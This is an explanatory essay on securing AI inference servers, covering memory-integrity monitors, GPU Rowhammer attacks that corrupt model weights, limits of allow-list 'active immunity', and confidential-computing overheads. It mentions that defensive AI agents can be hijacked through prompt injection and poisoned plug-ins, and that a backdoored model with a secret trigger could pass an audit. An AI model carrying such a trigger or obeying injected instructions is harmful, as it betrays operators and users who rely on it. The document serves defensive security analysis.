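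So hardware can do much better than periodic hashing, at least for the parts of a kernel that never change. But Moon lists several attacks that remain, including some that run from the processor's cache and some that reuse existing code. The prototypes were small systems on a chip, where the designers could connect the Snooper to the internal bus. On a modern server, much of the equivalent traffic stays inside the processor package, where a separate TPCM chip on the mainboard can't observe it. The processor's maker would have to build the Snooper in.

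### Making sense of another computer's memory

A monitor outside the host also has to interpret the bytes in memory. The kernel's code treats the data at a certain address as a list of processes, but an external monitor receives only the raw bytes. Researchers call this difference the semantic gap.

Programs and the kernel use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses using page tables. Copilot's card could use only physical addresses, so it had to repeat this translation to find the right bytes. For the main part of the Linux kernel the translation was simple, because one block of virtual addresses corresponded to one block of physical memory. Loadable modules were harder because two neighbouring 4-kilobyte pages of a module could be far apart in physical memory, so the card had to look up each page in the host's page tables and fetch it separately.

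The monitor therefore relies on data from the system it is checking. If an intruder moves the running kernel elsewhere and leaves a clean copy at the old location, the monitor may keep hashing the clean copy. Petroni and colleagues expected this to be difficult to sustain but did not rule it out.

A card on the bus also cannot use the locks that stop programs on the host from reading a shared list while another program is changing it. If the card reads the process list while the kernel is adding an entry, it may find a link that leads nowhere and report an attack that did not happen. Rereading works for lists that seldom change, but the process list changes so often that Petroni and colleagues doubted whether rereading would ever give a consistent picture. This is another reason to doubt the claim about process control blocks.

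One way around the semantic gap is for the host to report its own behaviour, so that less has to be inferred from outside. Chevalier, Villatel and colleagues (2018) modified the code that runs on the main processor so that it sends such reports to a monitor on an isolated co-processor, which uses them to detect attacks on firmware and similar highly privileged software after start-up. The agents in Trusted Computing 3.0 serve the same purpose. Both designs must prevent attackers from altering or faking the reports.

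Current servers usually have an input/output memory management unit (IOMMU), which limits which parts of memory each device can reach. This helps protect against a malicious card, but the host's operating system normally controls the IOMMU, so an intruder who controls the kernel might also be able to block a legitimate monitor's access to memory. A buyer should ask whether the TPCM's access to the host's memory goes through the IOMMU and who can change the IOMMU's settings.

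### Model weights after loading

All of these methods work best on a kernel, whose code is small and stays the same. Model weights also stay the same during inference, but they are far bigger. Hashing 1 terabyte of weights at 2 gigabytes per second takes 500 seconds. Even a monitor that hashed continuously would check each weight only once in that time, so it would catch a change to one weight that lasted half a second about 0.1% of the time.

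The hash of the approved file may also be the wrong reference for checking weights in memory. Inference programs often split the weights among several accelerators, and some convert them to a different number format while loading them. The bytes in memory then no longer match the file, even without tampering. Petroni and colleagues encountered the same problem with kernels, whose image in memory may differ from the one on the installation disc. An operator would have to compute a second set of reference values after loading the weights on a machine known to be clean, and recompute them whenever the layout changes.

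An accelerator could probably hash its own memory much faster, since large accelerators can read their memory at terabytes per second. But then the result depends on the accelerator's firmware, which the TPCM may not have checked.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed in *GPUHammer* that an attacker can change weights in an accelerator's memory without first taking over the server, at least on one widely used graphics processor (GPU). They used an effect called Rowhammer. Memory chips store bits as tiny electric charges arranged in rows, and when a program accesses one row very rapidly, charge can leak from the rows next to it until a bit flips. This lets a program alter data that it has no permission to write.

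Researchers found eight bits they could flip on an NVIDIA A6000 and used some of them to attack five image-recognition models. Before the attack, the models correctly identified between 57% and 80% of test images. Flipping a single bit reduced each model's accuracy to below 1%.

One bit can do so much damage because some bits in the 16-bit format these models used hold a number's digits and others hold its exponent, which sets its scale. If the highest exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, the weight becomes 65,536 times as large, so 0.01 becomes about 655. The wrong value then spreads through the rest of the calculation. Flips in the lower digits had almost no effect. The figures are the worst result from up to 50 attempts on each model, although about eight were usually enough for the most damaging bits.

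The attack required the attacker to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, with the GPU's error-correcting code (ECC) turned off. ECC stores extra bits with the data so that the hardware can repair a single flipped bit and detect two. The researchers found no flips on two other NVIDIA models, the A100 and the RTX 3080, though they could not say exactly why.

None of the checks described so far would have stopped this attack. The weights file keeps its approved hash, and the attacker's program makes no request to open it. Even a Vigilare-style monitor that checks for writes to the weights would find none, because the program accesses only its own memory. To detect the attack, the monitor would have to check for unusually rapid access to the same memory rows.

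NVIDIA responded by urging customers to switch on ECC, and said that the risk varies with the memory device, platform, design and settings (The Hacker News, 2025). This looked reasonable at the time, because Lin and colleagues had themselves found that ECC would stop their attack, though it would slow AI programs by 3% to 10% and take up about 6.5% of the memory.

ECC's protection lasted about a year. Other groups soon used flipped bits on GPUs to gain control of the whole computer. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then produced far more flips on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs, between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte with ECC off. At that rate, two or three flips sometimes fall within the same small group of bits, which is more than ECC can repair. With ECC on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until it was reset. They also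 gained full control of the host with ECC on, partly because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting such an error.

NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for researchers, the company now says that ECC alone is not a complete defence and recommends combining it with properly configured IOMMU isolation. A driver update does not fully solve the problem either, because the weakness is in the memory hardware. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the researchers plan to release their code on 15 November, so operators of shared GPUs of these types have a reason to act before then.

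All four of these GPUs use GDDR6 memory. The largest AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory instead, and the GPUThor results do not show whether they are equally vulnerable. GPUHammer also depended on the attacker and the victim sharing a GPU's memory. An operator can remove that condition by giving each GPU to only one customer at a time.

Periodic checks are more useful against flipped bits in a model's weights than against a half-second change to a kernel. A flipped bit normally stays flipped until the program reloads the weights, so a full pass over the accelerator's memory would find it, although the model might give bad answers for eight minutes first. A check that takes less work is to send the model a fixed set of test inputs every minute and compare its outputs with stored ones. This would reveal a collapse in accuracy like the one in GPUHammer within about a minute, but it could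 easily miss a change that affects only a few chosen inputs.

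## Can this kind of protection replace finding and patching vulnerabilities?

GPUHammer showed that an attacker can ruin a model while every file on the server keeps its approved hash. This casts doubt on a broad claim by supporters of active immunity, who argue that a computer that blocks everything unapproved no longer depends on finding and patching each flaw before an attacker uses it.

### The argument for active immunity

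The argument is most persuasive when set out in three steps:

1. Nobody can find every flaw in a large system.
2. A flaw does no harm by itself. To exploit it, an attacker has to make the system do something its owner did not approve.
3. A protection system that knows what the owner approved can block everything else, without knowing anything about the flaw or the attack.

With this kind of protection, a flaw stays in the software but an attacker can't exploit it. *Active Architecture Security*, a proposal for redesigning processors and operating systems, also aims to make vulnerabilities "impotent" instead of removing them all. In *An active immune protection design for industrial control system*, Sun, Hong and Wang (2021), who work for a Chinese trusted computing company, make the claim for the TPCM itself, saying that their design can identify and defend against unknown threats.

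The first step is well supported. *Artificial intelligence for cybersecurity* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a serious 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system.

Patching also takes time, even when the flaw is known. *VulShield* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as slow and difficult, which gives attackers time to exploit a published flaw. The WannaCry ransomware spread in 2017, about two months after Microsoft had released the patch. WannaCry put a new program on each machine to encrypt the files. A strict list of approved programs should have stopped that program from running, even on unpatched machines. A post on the blog Computer Architecture Today used WannaCry to argue for computers that are "off by default" instead of defences that react to each attack.

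In this argument, "unapproved" can refer to code, an operation or a result. If it refers to a result, the second step is true of every attack. For example, a thief who copies a model's weights produces a result that the owner did not approve. But a list of hashes can only identify unapproved code, and the TSB can only detect operations that its policy doesn't permit. The argument therefore holds only for attacks that need unapproved code or operations.

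### Forrest's computer immune system

Long before Trusted Computing 3.0, *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) proposed protecting a computer by teaching it to recognise "self". Somayaji's *Learning from the Immune System* describes this as the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer.

Their method imitated how the body selects T cells, a type of immune cell. The body makes T cells with partly random receptors and destroys those that react to its own proteins. The program cut a protected file into short pieces, generated random strings and discarded any that matched a piece. The remaining strings became detectors. If a detector later matched part of the file, the file had changed.

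A match did not have to be exact, so each detector covered many possible changes. If p is the chance that one detector matches a randomly changed piece, the chance that n detectors all miss the change is

P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0502 and 46 detectors, the predicted chance of missing a change is 9.4%. In simulations with different amounts of data, the detectors missed between 8.5% and 15.7% of changes. They did better against a real virus, which changed far more of the file. Two detectors missed the virus in 27% of trials, and ten missed it in none of 100 trials.

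The program had to generate about 35,000 random strings to get 46 detectors for just 512 bytes of data. One cryptographic hash would have caught all these changes with much less work. But Forrest and colleagues wanted protection that varied between computers, which a hash doesn't provide. Each computer made its own detectors, so an attacker who got past the detectors on one computer would probably be caught on another.

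Trusted Computing 3.0 is unlike the immune system in one important respect: it borrows the idea of "self" but lacks the variety between individuals. Its management centre can send the same reference values and rules to every machine, so an attack that gets around them on one machine is likely to work on all the others.

The 1994 paper also notes that a virus assembled entirely from pieces of the protected program would match no detector and so defeat the method. Forrest and colleagues thought such a virus would be very difficult to make.

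Two years later, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, applied the idea to running programs. They recorded the system calls a program made in normal use and listed which calls followed which within a short window. To profile the mail program sendmail, they sent 112 test messages covering as many normal variations as they could. These produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 entries in the list, so normal behaviour was surprisingly regular. They then ran several attacks and counted the sequences that did not match the list. The figures below are for windows of 11 calls.

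| Event | Abnormal sequences |
|---|---|
| Attack that makes sendmail write to a protected file | 5.2% |
| Attack that puts new code into the running sendmail, four runs | 1.7% to 5.3% |
| Attack on the printing program lpr | 2.2% |
| Attack through an old mail address that unpacks files | 0.3% |
| Two attacks that failed | 0.6% and 2.7% |
| Two mailboxes that forward to each other by mistake | 2.3% |

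Every attack produced some abnormal sequences, which is good evidence that a monitor can detect attacks it has no description of. But the forwarding mistake produced more of them than two of the successful attacks and one run of a third. A threshold low enough to catch the 0.3% attack would also flag this harmless fault. Forrest and colleagues set no threshold and called their results preliminary.

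They also acknowledged that the method assumes that exploiting a vulnerability makes a program issue some unusual short sequences of calls. This assumption is a version of the second step in the argument for active immunity that an experiment can test. They wrote that where it fails, the method "will almost certainly miss" the intrusion, and gave the example of an intruder who uses another person's account. They expected their system to complement conventional security and never proposed it as a replacement.

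### New code, reused code and altered data

Suppose an AI server's inference program decodes images with a library that has an undiscovered flaw, which lets a specially made image overwrite part of the program's memory. What the protection system can do depends on how the attacker uses this flaw.

An attacker might use a vulnerability to download and start a new program, as WannaCry did. The new program's hash is not on the list of approved programs, so the protection system refuses to run it. Active immunity handles this case best, and much ordinary malware works this way. If the attacker instead writes new code straight into the memory of the running program, a check on files won't detect it. But operating systems also have a rule that no part of memory may be both writable and executable, so the attacker can't run the new code.

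Attackers responded by reusing code already in the program. A large program contains millions of instructions, and an attacker who controls the order in which the processor runs small fragments of them can combine those fragments into a different program. Every fragment belongs to approved code, so all the hashes still match. Forrest and colleagues had thought that a virus that worked in much the same way would be very hard to make.

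In 2009, *Return-Oriented Rootkits*, by Hund, Holz and Freiling, showed that an attacker could build a rootkit from code already in an operating system's kernel. Their software searches a Windows kernel and its drivers for useful code fragments, then translates an attacker's program into a chain of them. It worked on ten different machines. They used it to write a rootkit and said that, because the rootkit adds no code to the kernel, it could bypass the best kernel protection of the time.

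NICKLE, one of the systems Hund and colleagues named, has a lot in common with a TPCM. It runs outside the operating system it protects, where an intruder in that system can't reach it. It compares the hash of any new kernel code with an approved value before the code runs for the first time. Hund and colleagues' rootkit got past NICKLE without breaking the hash function or the isolation, because it never introduced any new kernel code for NICKLE to check.

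The attack had limitations. Sorting programs built from fragments ran more than 100 times slower than normal ones, though a rootkit seldom needs to be fast. The attacker also needed access to an ordinary user account and knowledge of a vulnerability in the kernel or a driver. The need for a vulnerability doesn't justify giving up patching, because active immunity is supposed to make such a vulnerability harmless.

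An attacker can also leave the order of instructions alone and change only the data they work on. Suppose the inference program keeps a value in memory that is 1 if the current user is an administrator and 0 otherwise. If the faulty image changes the 0 to a 1, the program will run its approved instructions in a normal order and give that user administrator rights.

This technique can do much more than change a convenient value that happens to be within reach. In *Data-Oriented Programming* (2016), Hu, Shinde and colleagues examined nine real programs and found that eight contained the building blocks to carry out arbitrary computations by changing data alone. For two of the eight, they confirmed that an attacker could in principle compute anything a computer can. They also built three complete attacks, one of which made a program take commands over the network. All three worked with two standard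 defences switched on: random placement of programs in memory, and the ban on running data as code.

The second step of the argument is therefore false if "unapproved" refers to code, because an attack can produce a result the owner never approved while running only approved code.

### How much control-flow checks and behaviour rules help

Supporters can reply that a protection system can check more than hashes, including the order in which a program's instructions run and what the program does to the rest of the computer.

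Control-flow integrity checks the order in which a program's code runs. It works out in advance which jumps between parts of the program are legitimate and stops the program if it makes any other. Many recent processors help with a shadow stack, which keeps a protected copy of the address each function should return to. If the address the program is about to use differs from the copy, the processor stops the program. The rootkit that Hund and colleagues built relied on false return addresses, so a shadow stack would have made it much harder to run. Their study explicitly excluded such checks.

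These checks reduce code-reuse attacks but don't eliminate them. In *Control-Flow Bending*, Carlini, Barresi and colleagues (2015) tested the strictest fixed set of jumps that still lets a program work, and powerful attacks remained possible in five of six programs. Adding a shadow stack removed the attacker's ability to run arbitrary code in three of the six. The checks do even less against the attacks that Hu and colleagues studied, because those attacks follow jumps the program is allowed to make.

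Rules about behaviour limit what an attacker gains after taking over a program, however the takeover happened. If the policy never lets the inference program open the staff list, a hijacked inference program can't open it either.

The rules can also slow a theft down. An attacker who controls the inference program could send out 140 gigabytes of weights in less than two minutes over a connection that carries 1.25 gigabytes per second. If the rules limit the program to 1 megabyte per second, which is plenty for text answers, the theft takes about 39 hours, and defenders have a chance to notice it. The limit doesn't stop the attacker from copying users' conversations, which are small, or altering the answers.

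A determined attacker can also learn the rules and stay within them. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested this on pH, a system that Somayaji and Forrest had developed from the work on system calls. Wagner and Soto started with an existing attack script that pH would ordinarily detect, and rewrote it so that pH would classify its calls as normal. The new version still worked and went undetected. They assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works and roughly what it classifies as normal. This is a fair assumption for any widely sold product, and even more so for one that follows a published standard.

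Detectors like pH were weak partly because they recorded which calls a program made and ignored the details, such as which file it opened. Researchers later built detectors that also check those details, and the TSB's policy names the object too. These checks rule out the easiest disguises. However, some damage requires no unusual system call. Wagner and Soto give the example of a hijacked mail program that changes "is" to "isn't" in every third message from a company's chief executive. A hijacked inference program could alter a model's answers in the same way, and the TSB would have nothing to block.

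The table summarises these results. It assumes that the protection system itself keeps working.

| How the attacker uses the flaw | Hash checks | Control-flow checks | Behaviour rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a new program | Block it | Not needed | Limit the damage |
| Reuses approved code | Do not notice | Block many attacks | Limit the damage |
| Changes only data | Do not notice | Mostly do not notice | Limit the damage |

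A patch, by contrast, stops all three because it removes the flaw they share, but someone has to find that flaw first. Patching and active immunity each stop some attacks that the other doesn't, so an operator who gives up either one loses protection.

### Approved programs with known flaws

An approved program may still have serious flaws. In January 2022, Microsoft fixed a flaw in its boot loader that let attackers bypass Secure Boot, but it did not revoke the older boot loaders, which still carried valid Microsoft signatures. BlackLotus, a piece of malware that starts before Windows does, brought its own copy of an old boot loader, which Secure Boot accepted, and used the flaw to take control. It still worked on fully updated Windows 11 computers when the security company ESET published its analysis in March 2023.

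Microsoft couldn't revoke all the old boot loaders at once without breaking the recovery discs, backups and installation media that contained them. When it released the revocations in May 2023, it left them switched off by default so that administrators could prepare.

A TPCM would have blocked BlackLotus if the administrator had removed the old boot loader's hash from its list. But until January 2022 the vulnerable boot loader was the current one, and its hash would have been on every TPCM's list. Administrators had a reason to remove it only after somebody had found the flaw and Microsoft had released a replacement, so the list depends on the finding and patching that it is supposed to make unnecessary.

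Because a patch changes the file's hash, patching with such a list takes three steps:

1. Test the patch and add the new hash to the list.
2. Install the patch on every machine.
3. Remove the old hash.

If nobody removes the old hash from the list, an intruder can put the vulnerable version back, as BlackLotus did with the boot loader. A large organisation patches its machines in groups, so both hashes have to stay on the list for days or weeks. During that time, the list allows the vulnerable version even on patched machines, unless the management centre keeps a separate list for each group.

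### False alarms

A protection system that blocks everything it doesn't recognise will sometimes block legitimate work. Even a very low error rate produces many mistakes when the number of checks is large. If a system makes 10 million checks a day and wrongly rejects 0.01% of them, the result is

10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000 false alarms a day

If a system raises 1,000 false alarms a day and each takes five minutes to check, analysts need 83 hours to get through them, which is more than ten people's working day. If a real attack sets off ten more alarms that day, about 99 of every 100 alarms the analysts open will still be false. Analysts in this position tend to start ignoring alarms or to loosen the rules.

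Ten million checks a day is also a modest number, about 116 per second. At the same error rate, a server that made 10,000 checks per second would have 86,400 false alarms a day. To have only one a day, it would need an error rate of about one in 864 million.

Hash comparisons almost never fail by chance. Their false alarms come from outdated or incomplete lists, as with the forgotten BIOS update, so they arrive all at once and have a single cause. Rules about behaviour produce the steady trickle of false alarms that the calculation describes, because real programs keep doing unusual but harmless things, like the two mailboxes that forwarded to each other.

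If the policy is to block, each of the 1,000 errors is also a refused operation. The error rate therefore matters as much as the detection rate, and a buyer needs both figures from a vendor.

### AI systems that find vulnerabilities

Finding a serious flaw used to take a skilled person weeks or months, which limited how many patches defenders had to handle. This is changing quickly. Chen and colleagues report that in the FreeBSD case, Claude Mythos Preview also wrote the attack code without human help and gained full control of the system. They conclude that defenders will struggle to protect systems with static patching when attackers use AI agents to find unknown flaws automatically.

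This strengthens the case for protection that doesn't rely on knowing the flaw. Suppose an operator can test and install 20 patches a week, and AI tools raise the number that arrive from 15 to 60. The backlog then grows by 40 every week, so some known flaws will remain open. Blocking new programs and limiting what each program may do would at least restrict what an attacker could achieve while those flaws remain open. Li and colleagues describe a related approach, in which researchers build shields that stop attackers from exploiting a known flaw until it is patched.

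Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Global Times that finding flaws after development and then fixing them is "becoming increasingly inadequate". He was talking about weaknesses in AI models, which may develop new ones as they become more capable. That is a good reason to build in safety from the start, as he recommends, but it doesn't show that a list of approved hashes would help, because a model that gives dangerous answers may be the one the operator approved.

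AI-driven discovery also makes the protection system harder to maintain and secure. Each of the 60 patches needs a new reference value, so the backlog extends to the list of approved hashes. The protection system is also a large body of software, and nobody can find all its flaws either. AI tools can search it as they searched FreeBSD, and a flaw there would be more useful to an attacker than most because the protection system can access everything on the host.

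Evasion will probably get easier too. Wagner and Soto thought that checking all the ways to disguise an attack might take an attacker a lot of effort, and Hund and colleagues had automated much of the work of reusing code by 2009. An AI system that can write a working attack on its own may also be able to adapt it to a particular set of rules. None of the studies described here tested this against a TPCM.

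Defenders can use the same tools, and have the advantage of being able to search their own software before they release it. A small protection system benefits most, because defenders have a better chance of finding nearly all its flaws. Anderson's demand for a monitor small enough to verify has therefore become more important.

Adding AI agents to the defence brings further risks. Chen and colleagues warn that attackers can hijack a defensive agent through poisoned plug-ins or prompt injection, and that such agents often have high privileges. Like Shen and colleagues, they call for a move from passive patching to "active immunity", but they use the term more broadly. Their measures for AI agents include code audits, minimal privileges, isolation and independent outside checks. They also list AI-based vulnerability discovery among the research fields that will support security, so they clearly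 expect defenders to keep looking for flaws.

### Official advice to use both

Governments that recommend application control, which allows only approved programs to run, also recommend patching. For example, the Essential Eight, a set of basic measures from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, includes application control, patching applications, and patching operating systems.

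The agency does not let organisations patch more slowly because they have application control. The November 2023 version of its guidance asks them to patch internet-facing services within 48 hours if the vendor rates a flaw as critical or a working attack exists. At the highest level, its advice on application control also includes blocking the drivers on Microsoft's list of vulnerable drivers. Many of these are genuine, signed products with known vulnerabilities, as in the BlackLotus case, and someone had to find those vulnerabilities before the drivers could be listed.

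China's baseline standard for protecting information systems, GB/T 22239-2019, similarly combines provisions on trusted verification with instructions for operators to look for known vulnerabilities and patch them promptly after testing.

An operator who uses both can still choose what to patch first. On an AI server with a strict list of approved programs, a flaw that only lets an attacker start a new program can be patched a little later. A flaw in the image decoder is urgent because strangers can reach it over the network and exploit it without adding any code. Flaws in the kernel and the protection system are just as urgent, since an attacker who controls either may be able to switch off the checks that made it safe to delay other patches.

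## How does confidential computing protect models and data, and what does it cost?

Trusted Computing 3.0 tries to keep intruders from taking control of a computer. Confidential computing assumes that an attacker may already control or even own the computer, so it keeps a program and its data inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), out of reach of the main operating system and the operator.

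Disk encryption protects stored data, and web encryption protects data moving between computers, but a program normally has to decrypt data before working on them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects data during that work, and is meant to stop a dishonest administrator from copying a model's weights out of memory.

### Protecting the workload from the host

Trusted Computing 3.0 isolates the protection system and leaves the workload open to inspection. Confidential computing isolates the workload and leaves the host outside.

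| | Trusted Computing 3.0 | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated part | The protection system | The workload |
| Expected attacker | An intruder or malicious program on an honest operator's machine | The operator, its staff or anyone who controls the host's operating system |
| Who has to be trusted | The operator, who sets the policies, and the maker of the TPCM | The chip makers and the authors of the code inside the TEE |
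| Main response to a failed check | Block the program or stop the machine | Withhold keys and data |

The difference between a TPCM and a TEE matters most when one company runs another company's model. A TPCM gives the model's owner little protection against a cloud operator, because the operator usually controls the security management centre and could approve a program that copies the weights. A TEE is designed for this situation, but it does not protect against flaws in the inference program.

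The two designs also conflict. If an operator runs a TEE on a server with a TPCM, the TPCM can't read the protected memory to hash it. The agent in the host's kernel doesn't receive the inference program's system calls either, because they go to a separate operating system inside the TEE. If an attacker takes over the inference program through a malicious image, the TEE hides the attack from the host's monitor, just as it hides the users' data.

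The host can still count the bytes that leave the server, so a limit on outgoing traffic would slow down a theft of weights. More detailed monitoring has to run inside the TEE, where the monitor becomes part of the code that users have to trust and may share an operating system with the program it is checking.

### A protected inference service, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patients' records. A developer owns the model, and a cloud company owns the server, which has an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs. The hospital wants to hide the records from both the developer and the cloud company, and the developer wants to hide the model's weights from the cloud company.

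On such a server, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys the host never has. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). The hardware steps below follow *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). The key exchange resembles the one in *Attestable Audits* (2025), a proposal for testing secret models inside a TEE.

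1. The processor starts the confidential virtual machine, encrypts its memory and measures the software it loads.
2. The GPU starts in protected mode and checks that its firmware is genuine.
3. The processor and the GPU each sign a report of their state. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection to the virtual machine only after these reports pass verification.
4. The inference program creates a public key and a matching private key. The processor includes the public key in a signed report.
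5. The developer's key server checks the signatures and compares the measurements with its reference values. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights key with the program's public key and sends it.
6. The program decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU, encrypted again for the journey across the bus.
7. The hospital's software checks the reports too. Only then does it send the records, over a connection that ends inside the TEE.

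The developer needs both reports because a genuine confidential virtual machine could otherwise pass the weights to a GPU in ordinary mode, where the operator could read them. The report includes the public key so that the operator cannot pair a genuine report with a public key of its own. If it could, the developer would encrypt the weights key with the operator's public key, and the operator could decrypt it.

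The hospital also has to check the server before it sends any records. If it checked afterwards and found an ordinary server, the operator would already have the records.

Generating a new hardware report for every answer would be slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a faster method. At start-up, the program hashes the weights once and creates a signing key, which the hardware attests once. For each answer, the program uses this key to sign a hash covering the model, the instructions, the inputs and the output. The signed hash gives the hospital a receipt showing which model produced each summary.

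### What a valid report proves

A valid pair of reports proves that genuine chips with known firmware started a virtual machine whose initial software had a particular hash. This proof holds only if the chips work as designed and the manufacturers' signing keys stay secret.

The reports don't prove that the software is safe. Like any start-up measurement, they stay the same if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the approved program. A program that sends every prompt to its developer can also have a valid report. To rule that out, the hospital has to read the source code, or rely on someone who has, and confirm that this source produces the measured program.

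The hospital can't inspect the weights because the developer keeps them secret. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a way for the hospital to learn how they performed in an audit. An open-source server hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the attestation. The hospital can trust this hash because it can check the server's code. The audit also runs inside a TEE, and a separate certificate links its results, such as a score for resisting prompt injection, to the same hash.

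With such a certificate, the hospital knows that it is using the model the auditor tested, so a developer can't show the auditor one model and sell another. But the certificate can't reveal flaws the test missed. A poisoned model that behaves normally until it receives a secret phrase could score well, and the hash would only confirm that the hospital is using that same model.

### Why the cost depends on data transfer

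Protected mode hardly slows the arithmetic inside a GPU. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting and decrypting the commands and data that pass between chips. A model can therefore lose a lot of speed if it often stops computing to communicate, but otherwise it loses little.

In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured how much the protected mode slows AI models on the first NVIDIA generation to offer it. They ran three models on a single GPU with the mode on and off. On an H100 handling one request at a time, a model with 8 billion parameters lost 6.9% of its speed, one with 14 billion lost 4.6%, and one with 70 billion had no measurable loss. For the two smaller models, the wait for the first token (a word or part of a word) grew by 18% to 26% across the two types of GPU they tested.

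Zhu and colleagues concluded that the overhead shrinks as models grow. The result for the largest model is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because that model produced only about 2.5 tokens per second, below the roughly six they say a smooth experience requires. When generation is that slow, a small fixed delay is a negligible share of the total time.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, July 2026) reported larger losses. At a steady rate of requests, throughput fell by 15% for Mistral-7B and 17% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paper gives these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower throughput, measured with confidential computing on.

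Here the larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, lost more. One possible reason is that it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it may compute less between transfers than the 7-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues didn't trace the cause. They also ran the tests with Secure Boot off, so the figures may not apply to a fully secured server. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity on similar machines and then testing with real traffic.

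Asad and Grunseid give the best explanation of where the time goes. They used a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, a newer generation, and ran each test with protection on and off on the same machine. Sending the GPU one command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. The extra time per step of text generation is therefore roughly

extra time = number of commands × 12.25 microseconds

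In one test, the serving software sent about 185 commands per step, for a predicted increase of 2.27 milliseconds. The measured time per step rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Encryption took only 0.5% of the processor's time, so the number of transfers mattered far more than the amount of data.

An operator can reduce this slowdown by handling more requests in each step, which spreads the fixed delay over more work, or by having the software record a whole sequence of commands and send it as one. In an artificial test with 181 commands per step, the second method cut the protected step from 2.41 to 1.04 times its normal duration.

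Protected mode also slowed SGLang, a program for serving models. SGLang normally copies a finished token back to the main processor while the GPU works on the next one. In protected mode the GPU had to wait for each copy, which reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's throughput by 34% to 39%. Moving the copying to a separate worker removed nearly all of this delay, but the serving frameworks did not yet include that change as standard.

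### Several linked GPUs

Confidential computing also slows communication between linked GPUs. When a model is too large or too slow on one GPU, the operator can divide each layer's calculation among several, which then have to exchange partial results for every layer. On the B200 server the GPUs encrypt this traffic too, and the connections between them lost roughly 10% to 18% of their bandwidth, so this slowdown does depend on how much data they exchange.

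The table gives all losses as shares of the unprotected speed. The tests used different models, software and loads, so the rows can't be used to rank the hardware.

| Test | Model size | Setup | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 8 billion | One H100 | 6.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 70 billion | One H100 | None measurable |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 and 30 billion | One H100 | 15% and 17% |
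| Asad and Grunseid | 8 billion | One B200, standard software | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 72 billion | One B200, modified software | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 229 billion | Four B200s, modified software | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 229 billion | Eight B200s, modified software | 2.8% to 3.6% |

Using four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the loss because fewer GPUs had to exchange results, and the four delivered 94% of the throughput of the eight. With eight GPUs, the loss was about 14% for 256-token answers and about 3% for 2,048-token answers. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process the prompt, and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more tokens.

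Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange results. Training steps took 11% to 13% longer in two tests and 24% longer in a third that used an 8-bit number format. The paper's headline range of 10% to 13% excludes the third result.

Loading a model is also slower. At the speeds measured for one GPU, 140 gigabytes of weights would take under 3 seconds to cross the bus without protection and between 14 and 40 seconds with it. This delay is minor for a service that loads a model once a day, but serious for one that keeps switching models.

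The claim that confidential computing slows inference by 1% to 3% is credible for a well-tuned server generating long answers, but it isn't a safe assumption for a new installation. The "modified" row for one B200 is for a much larger model than the "standard" row, so the software change doesn't account for the whole difference. More direct evidence for the change comes from a test on a single GPU, where it cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the unprotected speed. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they measured speed but didn't test whether the protection holds.

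These studies also tested only single servers. The very largest models can need several, and protected mode on these GPUs blocks fast, direct transfers between a network card and GPU memory. The data must go through the main processors instead, and none of these studies measured how much this reduces performance. A newer standard for attaching devices to TEEs should allow direct transfers once the processors, GPUs and network cards all support it.

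Confidential inference doesn't always require a GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compared TEEs on processors and GPUs, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters among other workloads, and found that processors with AMX, Intel's built-in circuits for matrix arithmetic, can be more cost-efficient than confidential H100s. For a hospital that summarises a few hundred records a night with a small model, a server without a GPU might therefore be enough.

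### Ascend-CC

In the service described above, the hospital has to trust the Intel processor and the operating system inside the virtual machine as well as the GPU. In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), at Huawei's research centre in Zurich and ETH Zurich, tried to make the accelerator the only component that has to be trusted. They built a prototype by modifying the software and firmware of the Ascend 910A, a Huawei neural processing unit (NPU).

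The model's owner and the hospital each agree a secret key with the NPU. The host passes encrypted files to the NPU and tells it when to start, but never has the keys. The NPU then works in a strict order:

1. It cuts off the host's access to the memory that holds the model, the input and the working data.
2. It checks the list of operations that the host has asked it to perform.
3. It decrypts the model and the input, and runs the model.
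4. It encrypts the result with the hospital's key.
5. It gives the host access to the encrypted result.

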